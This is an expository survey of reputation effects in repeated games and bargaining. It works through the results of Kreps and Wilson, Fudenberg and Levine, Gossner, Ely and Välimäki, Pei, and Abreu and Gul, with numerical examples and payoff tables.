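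Kreps and colleagues first find a payoff that player 2 can guarantee herself. Suppose n rounds are left, she cooperated in the last round, and she thinks player 1 is the tit-for-tat type with probability q. She can cooperate until he defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Against tit-for-tat, this gives her n. Against the normal type, it gives her at least b, which is what she gets if he defects at once. Her expected payoff is therefore at least qn + b.

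If she defected in the previous round, she can make up for it by cooperating once. Both types of player 1 defect in that round, so she gets b and learns nothing about him. From the next round on, she can guarantee herself q(n − 1) + b, so her total is at least q(n − 1) + 2b.

The normal player 1 can use her guarantee to obtain one for himself. If he plays tit-for-tat, she does at least as well as she would against his equilibrium strategy, so she still gets at least q(n − 1) + 2b. A tit-for-tat player also never falls more than a − b behind his opponent, since he retaliates after each defection. His own total is therefore at least

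q(n − 1) + 2b − (a − b) = q(n − 1) + 3b − a.

Now suppose player 2 has just cooperated and the normal player 1 is tempted to defect. Defecting would reveal his type, so it would give him at most a now and 0 afterwards. If he cooperates, he gets at least b now, and his guarantee for the other n − 1 rounds is q(n − 2) + 3b − a. Cooperating is certain to be better if

b + q(n − 2) + 3b − a > a,

which is the same as

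n > (2a − 4b + 2q) / q.

As long as the normal player 1 imitates tit-for-tat, player 2 learns nothing and her belief stays at ε. He therefore keeps imitating it until at most (2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε rounds are left. With a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, this equals 2 + 5/ε, which is 52 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 502 for ε = 0.01. In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.1, he is certain to play tit-for-tat for the first 948. In a game of 50 rounds, the bound is longer than the game for either value of ε, so the proof doesn't guarantee that he plays tit-for-tat in any round.

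Player 2 might still defect earlier, but if she defects once and then returns to cooperation, she gets a + b = 1 over two rounds instead of 2. Kreps and colleagues use such losses to limit the total number of rounds in which anyone defects, again whatever the length of the game. Some equilibria may contain these wasteful defections. When ε = 0.1, both players cooperate in every round with more than 53 left, provided that no other sequential equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

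The limit grows much faster here than in the chain-store game as ε shrinks.

| ε | Final towns in which a rival might enter (b = 1/2) | Final rounds in which the normal player 1 might stop imitating tit-for-tat (a = 1.5, b = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 52 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 502 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 5,002 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 5,000,002 |

In the chain-store game, each fight at least doubles the probability that entrants assign to the commitment type, so it soon becomes large even if it starts at a very small ε. The prisoners' dilemma proof doesn't use this growth. It compares a gain of about εn from continued cooperation with a fixed loss, so n has to grow in proportion to 1/ε. The prisoners' dilemma column gives only an upper limit on the length of the final phase, not the actual length as in the chain-store column.

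Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose. In their example, a = 1.5, b = −1 and player 2 is certain that she faces the tit-for-tat type. Their result then rules out defection only while more than 10 rounds are left, although she would defect only in the last round.

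## How much can a patient player gain by imitating the type, and when does this fail?

Kreps and Wilson had to work out the chain-store equilibrium town by town. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives a lower bound on the long-lived player's payoff that holds in every Nash equilibrium and doesn't require solving the game. It applies when that player faces an endless series of opponents who each play once. The bound is what the normal type would earn by copying the commitment type in every period. Its equilibrium payoff cannot be lower, because it could always switch to copying.

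### Counting the surprises

Mailath and Samuelson use the example of a firm that serves a new customer each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a customised or a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single period, the firm earns more from low effort. The customer prefers the customised product only if she thinks high effort is more than 50% likely. If everyone knows that the firm is normal and patient, its average payoff can be anything from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium. Manea's *Reputation* gives the general result, which Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin proved in 1988. If the long-lived player is patient enough, then for any payoff above a certain minimum, there is an equilibrium in which the player gets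 that payoff.

Suppose that with probability ε the firm is a commitment type that always exerts high effort, and that the normal firm copies it. A customer chooses the standard product only if she thinks the probability of high effort is at most one half. If customers then see high effort, the probability they assign to the commitment type at least doubles, as it does after a fight in the chain-store game. In other periods this probability may stay the same, but it never falls.

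If ε is 0.01, six doublings bring it to 0.64. The next customer then expects high effort with a probability of at least 0.64 and chooses the customised product. At most six customers can therefore choose the standard one. More generally, let η be the probability of the committed action above which opponents are sure to give their best reply to it. Each other reply multiplies the type's probability by at least 1/η, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so the number of such replies is at most

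ln ε / ln η.

With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.5, this is 6.6, which again allows at most six.

The six periods could come at any time, but they reduce the firm's payoff most if they come first. If the firm gets 0 in each of them and 2 in every later period, its discounted average payoff is 2δ⁶. For ε = 0.000001, the limit is 19 periods, and the guaranteed payoff is 2δ¹⁹.

| δ | Guaranteed payoff, ε = 0.01 | Guaranteed payoff, ε = 0.000001 |
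|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.96 |

The firm can always get 1 by exerting low effort, so a guarantee below 1 is useless. But for any fixed ε, the guarantee approaches the firm's Stackelberg payoff of 2 as δ approaches 1. The Stackelberg payoff is the most the firm could earn by publicly committing to one of its two effort levels. The guarantee holds whatever other types customers think the firm might be, because the argument uses only the probability of the type the firm imitates.

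In the bound, six bad periods are a small loss because the game continues after them. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that the loss may not be small if the opponents' actions can end the game, as when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank. If each customer who distrusted the firm had a one-in-two chance of putting it out of business, its chance of surviving six of them would be less than 2%.

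### When customers see only results

Customers often see how a purchase turned out but not how hard the firm tried. A bad result after high effort then lowers the probability customers assign to the commitment type, so counting doublings no longer works. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Fudenberg and Levine's second paper on the subject, extends the bound to this case. Olivier Gossner published a shorter proof in 2011, which Mailath and Samuelson present.

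Gossner's proof uses relative entropy, which measures how badly a forecast q performs when the true probabilities are p:

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The error in customers' forecast is the expected value of ln(p/q), where p is the true probability of a series of results and q is the probability customers give it. This error is zero if the forecast is correct and positive otherwise. If the normal firm always makes high effort, its results have the same probabilities as the commitment type's. Customers initially give the commitment type a probability of ε, so they must give any series of results at least ε times its true probability. Therefore p/q is at most 1/ε, and the error in forecasting the whole series is at most −ln ε, however long the series. For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 4.6.

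The error for the whole series also equals the sum of the expected errors in each period. A customer who chooses the standard product makes an error of at least d*, so the expected number of such customers is at most −ln ε / d*. When customers see effort directly, d* is ln 2, or 0.69, and the limit is 6.6, as before.

Now suppose a good result follows high effort two-thirds of the time and low effort one-third of the time. A customer who thinks the two effort levels equally likely expects a good result half the time, when the true figure is two-thirds. Her error is only 0.057, so the limit rises to about 81 customers. The firm loses 2 each time a customer chooses the standard product, which gives it an average payoff of at least

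2 − 2(1 − δ)(−ln ε)/d*.

With δ = 0.999, this is 1.84. With δ = 0.99, it is 0.37, which is no help to the firm.

Noise weakens the guarantee but can make a reputation more valuable. With these results and no commitment type, the only sequential equilibrium has low effort in every period and a payoff of 1, however patient the firm is. A 1% probability of the commitment type can therefore raise a very patient firm's payoff from 1 to at least 1.84.

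The 1992 paper also gives an upper bound on what the normal type can earn. If different strategies produce different patterns of results, then for almost all payoffs both bounds approach the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1, where the Stackelberg payoff now allows for commitments to randomise. In the product example, a firm known to make high effort slightly more than half the time would still sell the customised product and earn almost 2.5. But customers take longer to recognise such a firm. Even when they see effort directly, distinguishing a firm that makes high effort two-thirds of the time from one that does so half the time is as hard as in the noisy example, so the limit is again about 81 customers.

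The same method applies when customers receive news about the firm's type that does not depend on its effort. Mailath and Samuelson describe a result by Ju Hu in which the news after each period points to the wrong type with probability α. Such news raises the limit on total error by a fixed amount per period, so the firm may have to win customers over repeatedly. If customers see effort directly and α is 0.4, a very patient firm is still guaranteed a payoff of about 1.77. If α is below about 0.22, the bound guarantees it nothing.

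### Actions that customers never see

The counting argument works only if opponents observe something that depends on the committed action whenever they don't play a best reply to it. A small change in the order of moves can prevent this. Suppose the customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only if she does. If she doesn't buy, both get 0. If she buys, high effort gives each 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1.

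If ε is below one half and a customer expects a normal firm to choose low effort, she stays away. Nobody sees what the firm would have done, so the next customer has the same belief and stays away too. The firm earns 0 forever, although it could earn 1 in each period if customers trusted it to choose high effort. Mailath and Samuelson note that the firm's payoff can be 0 even in a sequential equilibrium.

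Levine and Fudenberg adjust their bound for such games. The worst case for the firm now includes any customer reply that is best against some strategy she could not tell apart from the committed one. High and low effort look the same to a customer who stays away, and staying away is her best reply to low effort, so the guarantee falls to 0. The chain-store game does not have this problem. An entrant who stays out learns nothing about how the incumbent would respond, but staying out is what the incumbent wants, and an entrant who comes in always sees the response.

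Pei (2020), in *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values*, suggests adding a small proportion of customers who buy regardless of what they expect. The firm would then have occasional chances to show later customers what it does.

### Commitments that the player chooses

So far, Nature has decided whether the player is committed. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that an incumbent might instead have committed itself to fighting, for instance by giving its managers contracts that reward fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, add this choice to the chain-store game. With probability ε, the incumbent can bind itself at the start to a plan for every town. Its rivals see a signal of the plan that is very rarely wrong. In the only sequential equilibrium outcome, every rival enters and the incumbent never fights, as in Selten's original game.

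Their argument extends Bagwell's 1995 criticism of models in which a leader gains by committing first. In equilibrium, the entrants correctly anticipate the plan that a committed incumbent will choose, so if the signal shows a different plan, they conclude that the signal is wrong. Changing the plan therefore does not affect who enters.

Suppose the committed incumbent's plan is to fight in some towns, and consider the last of them. Fighting there deters no later rival, so the fight can be worth planning only if it keeps that town's entrant out. A normal incumbent would accommodate her. Because the normal incumbent has behaved exactly like the committed one until then, she still thinks the incumbent is committed with probability ε, which is too low to deter her. She enters, and the committed incumbent would have done better by planning to accommodate her. Therefore, no plan that includes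 a fight can be part of an equilibrium.

Adolph and Wolfstetter allow only pure strategies. In Bagwell's game, mixed strategies allow another equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value. Their result also does not apply to a type that Nature has made aggressive. Such a type fights even though nobody would notice if it planned otherwise, so noise only slows rivals' learning about it.

A firm may gain from making announcements if customers think it might be honest. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), a firm's cost of high effort varies, and the firm tells each customer what it intends to do. An honest firm chooses its announcements freely but always keeps its word. Suppose the cost is low 70% of the time, and high effort for a trusting customer gives the firm 1 when the cost is low and −1 when it is high. The firm gets 0 if the customer does not trust it and it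 exerts low effort. If the possible commitment type always exerts high effort, there is an equilibrium in which a patient firm gets only 0.4. If customers believed its announcements, it could promise high effort only when the cost was low and earn 0.7.

An honest type does not guarantee this payoff. If customers believe that a promise of high effort comes from a dishonest firm, an honest firm prefers to promise low effort, and everyone gets 0. Fudenberg and colleagues avoid this by assuming that sometimes only one effort level is available. An honest firm must promise high effort when that is the only level available, so a promise can change customers' beliefs only by a limited amount, and the counting argument applies again. If each effort level is the only one available 1% of the time, a patient firm is guaranteed about 0.67.

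### Patient opponents

A customer who plays once needs to predict only what the firm will do now. An opponent who keeps playing must also consider how the firm will later respond to her, and she may not learn this from seeing the committed action many times. Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from Klaus Schmidt's 1993 work. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
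| Top | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 would like to commit to Top, because player 2's best reply is Left, which gives both players 10. Suppose he is normal with probability 0.8, a type who always plays Top with probability 0.1, and an enforcer with probability 0.1. The enforcer plays Top as long as player 2 alternates between Left and Right, and switches to Bottom forever if she does anything else.

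In one equilibrium, all three types play Top in every period and player 2 alternates, averaging about 9.5. If she played Left every time, she would get 10 from the first two types but at most 1 from the enforcer, an average of at most 9.1. She therefore keeps alternating, although she is certain that player 1 will play Top. A patient normal player 1 averages only about 1.5. Playing Bottom would not help him, because it would reveal him as normal, and both players would then get 1 in every later period.

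The enforcer can be much rarer if player 2 loses less by alternating. If (Top, Right) gave her 9.99 instead of 9, she would lose an average of only 0.005 per period by alternating, and an enforcer with a probability of 0.06% would be enough to stop her from always playing Left.

Schmidt found that this fear has no effect in games of conflicting interests, where the committed action holds player 2 to her minmax payoff. This is the lowest payoff her opponent can force on her when she replies as well as she can. No punishment can give her less, so she has no reason to avoid her best reply, and player 1 can still secure nearly his Stackelberg payoff if he is patient enough compared with player 2. The chain store game has conflicting interests because a fight is already the worst the incumbent can do to an entrant. The product example does not, because the customer does well when the firm exerts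 high effort.

For other games, *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* (Thomas, Cripps and Schmidt, 1996) gives a weaker bound. Player 2 may not give her best reply to the committed action, but in the long run she will not accept less than her minmax payoff. In the earlier battle of the sexes, coordinating gives 3 to the player whose favourite they choose and 1 to the other, and failing to coordinate gives both 0. Her minmax payoff is 3/4. If player 1 always chooses his favourite, she must choose it too at least three-quarters of the time to average 3/4, so he is sure of about 9/4, compared with a Stackelberg payoff of 3.

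Thomas and colleagues prove that this bound holds whatever other types are possible, and that the possibility of this one type guarantees nothing higher. Adding types whose plans depend on past play doesn't raise the bound either, as long as the plans are finitely complicated. Mailath and Samuelson describe two ways to get more. Celentani and colleagues (1996) assume that player 1 sees player 2's actions only through noise. He therefore sometimes punishes her by mistake, so she learns what his punishments are and need not fear hidden ones. Evans and Thomas (1997) add a type that punishes player 2 for one period after her first failure to cooperate, two after her second, and so on without limit. This type can guarantee a normal player 1 more than his Stackelberg payoff, but it is harder to explain why player 2 would suspect that he is this type.

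All these results assume that player 1 is much more patient than player 2. Some asymmetry is necessary because the two players usually cannot both receive their Stackelberg payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, for example, each would need the other to accept a less preferred outcome.

### When good service looks bad

A normal player gains by copying a good type. But if opponents suspect he is a bad type, trying not to look like one can leave him worse off than if they had no doubts about him. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki published the standard example in 2003, and Mailath and Samuelson describe a simple version. Each customer needs either a major or a minor service, with equal probability, and only the firm can tell which. The right service gives the customer and the firm 1 each, the wrong one gives them −2 each, and both get 0 if she does not hire the firm. A normal firm therefore wants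 what the customer wants. A bad firm always provides the major service.

Suppose customers think the firm is bad with probability 0.01, and expect a normal firm to provide the right service, which is a major one half the time. A bad firm always provides a major service, so each major service doubles the odds that the firm is bad, and one minor service would prove that it is normal. A customer hires the firm only if she thinks it is bad with probability at most 2/3. After seven major services in a row, that probability is 56%, so she still hires it. After an eighth, it would be 72%, and nobody would hire the firm again.

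Suppose the eighth customer also needs the major service. With δ = 0.9, providing it gives a normal firm 1 now and nothing later, a discounted average of 0.1. Providing the minor service gives it −2 now but proves that it is normal. If customers then hire it forever, its average is −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, so it provides the wrong service.

The eighth customer foresees this and does not hire the firm, because a normal firm that provides the minor service regardless of what she needs gives her an average payoff of −0.5. The seventh major service is now the one that would end the firm's business, so the same reasoning applies to the seventh customer, then to the sixth, and so on. Ely and Välimäki prove that no customer ever hires a sufficiently patient firm. Patience makes the problem worse because a patient firm cares more about showing that it is not the bad type. Without the bad type, there is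 an equilibrium in which every customer hires the firm and gets the right service.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify two conditions behind this result: opponents can refuse to take part, and any action that would make them want to take part might also look like a sign of a bad type. Ely and colleagues also allow for a type committed to the ideal action. If this type is likely enough, reputation need not be bad. But when all the commitment types are unlikely, reputation can be bad even if this type is common compared with the others.

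### Reputations that fade

Fudenberg and Levine's bound applies to the firm's expected average payoff at the start of the game, which can be high even if the firm's reputation doesn't last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that customers who see only noisy results eventually become almost certain that a normal firm is normal.

Mailath and Samuelson's version of the proof assumes that customers stay in doubt about the firm's type for ever, and derives a contradiction. Customers would have to believe that a normal firm behaves almost exactly like the committed one, because otherwise they could use the results to tell the two apart. They would then choose the customised product whatever the latest results were. A normal firm would eventually work this out and make low effort, since a bad result would do it no harm for a long time. It would therefore not behave like the committed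 type, which contradicts what customers believe.

In the example where good results follow high effort two-thirds of the time, a sufficiently patient firm has an equilibrium worth more than 1.75 at the start. Yet play will almost certainly settle into low effort and standard products for good. This is consistent with the bound because the decline can come late when δ is close to 1, and a later decline has less effect on the average payoff. A lucky run of results can revive the reputation for a while, but this becomes less likely over time.

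The decline matters more to late customers, and to an economist who studies a firm without knowing how long it has been trading. It also depends on noise in what customers observe about effort. If they see effort directly, there are equilibria in which a normal firm makes high effort forever and nobody learns its type.

Reputations can last if something keeps renewing customers' doubt about the firm's type. For example, in each period a new firm of unknown type may secretly take over the business. The probability of the commitment type then cannot fall below a certain level, and a patient enough firm always has a reputation worth protecting. Customers may also see only the firm's recent actions. In Qingmin Liu's model of this case, a normal firm repeatedly builds a good record and then exploits it.

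Customers' fear of a bad type can also keep a normal firm working hard. In a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson, customers suspect the firm of being incapable of high effort, rather than committed to it. If the firm's type never changes, customers can become so sure it is capable that a bad result hardly affects their opinion, and the firm stops working hard. If an incapable owner might take over at any time, customers never become that sure. If effort also costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which a capable firm always works hard, so it can benefit from its customers' continuing doubt.

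### Types that also reveal quality

Copying the committed action convinces opponents that the player will keep taking it, but this is not enough if their best reply also depends on something else that only he knows. In an example of Pei's, a firm knows whether its product's quality is high or low, and the quality never changes. Each payoff pair lists the firm's payoff first.

| | High quality, customer trusts | High quality, customer does not | Low quality, customer trusts | Low quality, customer does not |
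|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1, 1 | −1, 0 | 2/3, −1 | −4/3, 0 |
| Low effort | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The customer gains from trusting the firm only if both quality and effort are high. Customers see past effort but not past customers' payoffs, so they can judge quality only by effort. If they think that high effort comes mostly from low-quality firms, a high-quality firm that makes high effort suggests that its product is poor, but it loses its reputation for effort if it makes low effort. Pei proves that whenever the best reply to the committed action depends on a hidden fact, such as quality here, and commitment types are rare enough, the long-lived player's payoff function can be chosen so that some equilibrium gives him less than his commitment payoff.

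The payoffs in the table are not among them, because high effort costs a high-quality firm less (1 instead of 4/3) and customers gain more from that firm's effort. A low-quality firm will therefore keep exerting high effort only if a high-quality firm does too. If the probability of high quality is above one half, a patient firm is guaranteed a payoff of nearly 1 if its quality is high and 2/3 if its quality is low.

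If the probability that the firm has high quality is below one half, Pei finds that the firm's behaviour is the same in every equilibrium. Suppose this probability is 0.3 and commitment types are very rare. A high-quality firm always makes high effort. A low-quality firm does the same with a probability of about 3/7, and otherwise makes low effort for ever. About half the firms that make high effort therefore have high quality, which makes customers indifferent between trusting such a firm and not. They trust it about two-thirds of the time, just often enough to make a low-quality firm willing to imitate. A patient high-quality firm's average payoff is about 1/3.

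The problem is worse if the commitment type sometimes varies its action. Pei (2021), in *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions*, gives the example of an ethical firm that provides good service unless its worker is sick. Customers cannot see whether the worker is sick, so the firm's service seems random to them. Seeing an action can never make a type that always takes it less likely, but a type that takes it only 99% of the time becomes less likely relative to one that always does.

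In Pei's example, the firm is in a good state or one of two mediocre states, 1 and 2. The commitment type exists only in the good state, and each mediocre firm is three times as likely as the commitment type. If the firm makes high effort, a customer's payoffs are as follows:

| State | Good product | Mediocre product 1 | Mediocre product 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediocre 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 0 |
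| Mediocre 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 |

If the commitment type always makes high effort, a patient firm in the good state is sure of a payoff of nearly 1. Now suppose the commitment type very rarely makes medium effort instead. In one equilibrium, mediocre firm 1 begins with high effort and mediocre firm 2 begins with medium effort. After that, both behave like the commitment type, so customers learn nothing more.

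A customer who sees high effort in the first period thinks mediocre firm 1 is slightly more than three times as likely as the commitment type. She would be indifferent between the good product and mediocre product 1 if it were exactly three times as likely, so she chooses mediocre product 1. If she sees medium effort, she concludes that she almost certainly faces mediocre firm 2 and chooses its product. A good firm cannot persuade customers to buy the good product, whatever it does at the start, so it makes low effort forever and gets 1/2. This equilibrium exists however rarely the commitment type makes medium effort, and even if customers are almost certain from the start that the state is good.

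### Customers who cannot read the evidence

Customers may also be unsure what the evidence means. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, give the example of environmental labels, some strict and others worthless. The firm knows which kind its label is, but customers do not. A clean firm with one kind of label may produce the same record as a dirty firm with another. Copying a type that always acts cleanly may then fail to convince anyone, and equilibria with low payoffs become possible again.

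Deb and Ishii restore the bound with a type that alternates forever between actions that teach customers how to read the label and actions the firm wants to be known for. This works if the firm has enough different actions. Teaching only at the start is generally not enough, even if it lasts a long time.

Customers in Deb and Ishii's model give some probability to the correct reading of the evidence, while those in Vong's model are certain of a slightly wrong one. In the earlier example, customers expected a committed firm to produce good results 81% of the time, when high effort really produces them 80% of the time and low effort 40%. Without a commitment type, a patient firm can earn at most 1.5 in the product game. A reputation would guarantee it nearly 2 if customers had the right figure, but with the wrong figure it still gets at most 1.5. Gossner's argument fails here because it assumes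 that customers give at least a small probability to the firm's actual pattern of results over the whole series, and these customers expect a committed firm to produce a share of good results that no firm can achieve.

Vong proves that the payoff a firm's reputation guarantees depends on whether the firm could produce the pattern of results customers expect, not on how wrong those expectations are. Suppose the commitment type makes high effort 60% of the time, which gives 64% good results, but customers expect 65% from it. A normal firm can produce 65% by making high effort 62.5% of the time. Its reputation then guarantees it nearly 2.375 instead of 2.4, as if the commitment type also made high effort 62.5% of the time.

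Randomising does not always protect a reputation from such errors. Suppose 10% of customer reports are inconclusive whatever the firm does, but customers expect only 9% to be inconclusive if the firm is committed. The firm cannot change the actual share by mixing high and low effort, so it loses the guarantee, however small the error.

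## What do committed types do to bargaining and contracts?

In most of the games so far, only one player had a reputation to protect, but in bargaining each side may suspect that the other will never give way. A normal player on either side can exploit that suspicion. Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) provides the standard model, in which the equilibrium is a war of attrition like the one between Kreps and Wilson's incumbent and its single rival.

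### How fast each side gives in

Two players have a dollar to divide. With probability εᵢ, player i is a commitment type who demands a share αᵢ and never accepts less. The two demands add to more than 1. A normal player starts by making the same demand as the commitment type, but can concede at any moment. A player who concedes gives the opponent her full demand and keeps the rest. Player i discounts future payoffs at rate rᵢ. At a rate of 0.1 per month, a dollar received in a month is worth about 90 cents now.

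Normal players randomise over when to concede, so each must be indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. If player i concedes, he gets 1 − αⱼ. Waiting delays this payoff, which costs him rᵢ(1 − αⱼ) per unit of time. But if player j concedes first, he gets αᵢ instead, a gain of αᵢ + αⱼ − 1. The two balance if player j concedes at the rate λⱼ that satisfies

λⱼ(αᵢ + αⱼ − 1) = rᵢ(1 − αⱼ).

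Exchanging the labels gives player i's own rate:

λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1).

Player i concedes at a rate that keeps his opponent willing to wait, so that rate depends on her impatience. It also falls as his own demand rises.

Only normal players concede, so holding out is evidence of commitment. By Bayes' rule, the belief that player i is committed grows as εᵢe^(λᵢt), and reaches 1 at time

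Tᵢ = −ln(εᵢ) / λᵢ.

Both reputations must be complete at the same moment. Suppose player 2's were complete first. A normal player 1 would then concede immediately, since he would know that player 2 never will. A normal player 2 would foresee this and not concede just beforehand. But her reputation can rise only while a normal player 2 might be conceding, so it could not have become complete at that moment. The player whose reputation would otherwise be complete later must therefore concede at the start with some probability, so that not conceding raises that player's reputation enough to catch up.

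### A race between two reputations

Suppose both players demand 0.6 of the surplus and discount payoffs at a rate of 0.1 per month. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 per month. If player 1 is committed with probability 0.01 and player 2 with probability 0.05, player 1 would have to hold out for 23 months before player 2 became certain that player 1 was committed. Player 2 would have to hold out for 15 months to make player 1 certain.

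To finish on time, player 1 needs a starting reputation of 0.05. He concedes at once with probability 0.8, so if he does not, player 2's belief that he is committed rises by Bayes' rule from 0.01 to 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. A normal player 2 has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, while a normal player 1 expects only the 0.4 he gets by conceding.

If both probabilities were divided by 100, the players would take 46 and 38 months to complete their reputations, but the gap would still be 8 months and player 1 would still concede at once with probability 1 − 0.0001/0.0005 = 0.8.

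| Probability that player 1 is committed | Probability that player 2 is committed | Probability that player 1 concedes at once | Normal player 1's payoff | Normal player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The effect depends on the ratio of the two players' probabilities of being committed types, and it does not vanish as those probabilities approach zero. This is consistent with the earlier result that a small perturbation cannot create new Nash outcomes, because this war of attrition already has many equilibria without commitment types, including one for every probability that player 1 concedes immediately. The ratio selects one of these equilibria.

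In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which has no commitment types, equally patient players who alternate frequent offers get half the dollar each. In the third row of the table, both players get less than half, because they lose about a fifth of the dollar through delay. A player gains from possibly being committed only if the other player is less likely to be committed.

### When players choose what to demand

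The ratio matters in this way only if the two concession rates are equal. In general, as Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, shows, a player i who would finish later concedes at once with probability

1 − εᵢεⱼ^(−λᵢ/λⱼ).

Suppose player 2 demands 0.5 instead of 0.6. Player 1 then concedes at a rate of 0.4 per month and player 2 at 0.5, so her reputation grows faster. If player 1 is committed with probability 0.05 and player 2 with probability 0.01, his higher initial reputation outweighs her faster growth, and she concedes at once 58% of the time. If the probabilities are five in a million and one in a million, reputations take much longer to build, so her faster growth outweighs the same fivefold disadvantage. Player 1 then concedes at once 68% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the probabilities shrink further.

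Moderate demands are therefore an advantage when commitment is rare. Abreu and Gul also let normal players choose which of several commitment types to imitate. If the two players' probabilities of commitment shrink at similar rates and there are types with nearly every possible demand, player i's payoff approaches

rⱼ / (rᵢ + rⱼ).

When the players are equally patient, either can secure nearly half the dollar by demanding half. An opponent who demanded more would concede at a slower rate during a standoff, and so would build a reputation for commitment more slowly. That opponent would therefore almost certainly give in at the start. Delay disappears, and the players divide the dollar as in Rubinstein's model. Doubts about whether a player is committed still influence play, but neither player gains from being somewhat more likely to be committed.

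*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a variant by Shinsuke Kambe in which players choose any demands they like and then, with small probabilities, become committed to them. They choose demands that add up to 1 and would make the race a tie. With equal patience and commitment probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, these demands are about 0.39 and 0.61. Dividing both probabilities by 100 changes the demands to about 0.45 and 0.55. The advantage of being five times as likely to become committed therefore shrinks as commitment becomes rarer, though it would not shrink if both demands were fixed at 0.6.

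### Why a compromise amounts to giving in

The model seems to leave out the most natural move in bargaining, offering a compromise. Abreu and Gul show that this omission makes almost no difference if both players can make offers frequently. Their argument builds on a 1991 result by Roger Myerson for the case where only one player might be committed.

Suppose player 1 offers to split the dollar equally. A commitment type would never do that, so player 2 now knows that he is normal, while he still suspects that she is committed to 0.6. If she keeps demanding 0.6, he will hold out only while he expects her to give way soon. Each time she does not, he thinks it more likely that she is committed. As in the counting argument for patient players, she can defy his expectation only a limited number of times, so there is a limit to how long he holds out before giving in.

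Shortly before that date, a normal player 2 would not accept much less than 0.6, because she could get 0.6 by waiting. Player 1 could then gain almost nothing by holding out unless she was very likely to give way almost immediately. But each time she is very likely to give way and doesn't, the probability that she is normal falls sharply, so this cannot happen many times. When offers are frequent, the latest date is therefore almost immediate. If player 1 offers a compromise, he ends up with about 0.4, the same as if he had conceded.

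Abreu and Gul's equilibrium therefore stays almost the same whatever the order and spacing of offers, although with several possible types it can matter who states a demand first. In Rubinstein's model, timing matters a great deal, even when delays are short. If two players are equally impatient but one takes two seconds to make a counter-offer and the other takes one, the slower player gets a third of the dollar instead of half.

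### One reputation in two disputes

*Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies a central player who bargains with two others at once, such as a firm with two unions. Every player demands the same share and is equally impatient. The firm is either committed in both disputes or normal in both, and everyone sees every concession. If the firm concedes to one union, the other learns that the firm is normal, and the firm then has to concede to that union too.

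If one union is more likely to be committed than either the firm or the other union, the link between the disputes changes the payoffs. Otherwise, each player's expected payoff is the same as in two separate negotiations. Suppose each dispute is over one dollar, all demands are 0.6, and the probabilities of commitment are 0.01 for the weak union, 0.02 for the firm and 0.08 for the strong union.

At first, the strong union does not concede. The firm's delay postpones both settlements, but only the weak union might concede. To keep the firm willing to wait, the weak union must therefore concede at 0.4 per month, twice the usual rate, and its reputation also grows twice as fast. The strong union begins to concede once the reputations of the firm and the weak union have both reached 0.08. The weak union would reach that level in 5.2 months and the firm in 6.9, so the firm has to catch up by conceding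 to both unions at the start with probability 0.29.

| Normal player's expected payoff | Two separate negotiations | One reputation for both |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, from both disputes | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Strong union | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Weak union | 0.40 | 0.46 |

In a separate negotiation, the weak union would concede to the firm at once half the time. When the disputes are linked, the firm concedes to the weak union, even though the firm is twice as likely as that union to be committed. The weak union gains more if the firm has more at stake with the strong union. If that dispute is over three dollars, the firm concedes at once with probability 0.58, and the weak union's payoff rises to about 0.52.

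The link never helps the firm. If the firm is no more likely to be committed than either union, its total payoff does not change, but the strong union still loses and the weak union gains.

This reversal persists when commitment becomes very rare. Dividing all three probabilities by 100 leaves every number in the table unchanged, and Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that the firm's loss stays above zero as the probabilities vanish in fixed proportions. They fix everyone's demand at the same share, though. With two players, the ratio also keeps its effect when demands are fixed this way, but the effect fades when the players can choose among many demands. The firm's loss might also fade if the three players had that choice.

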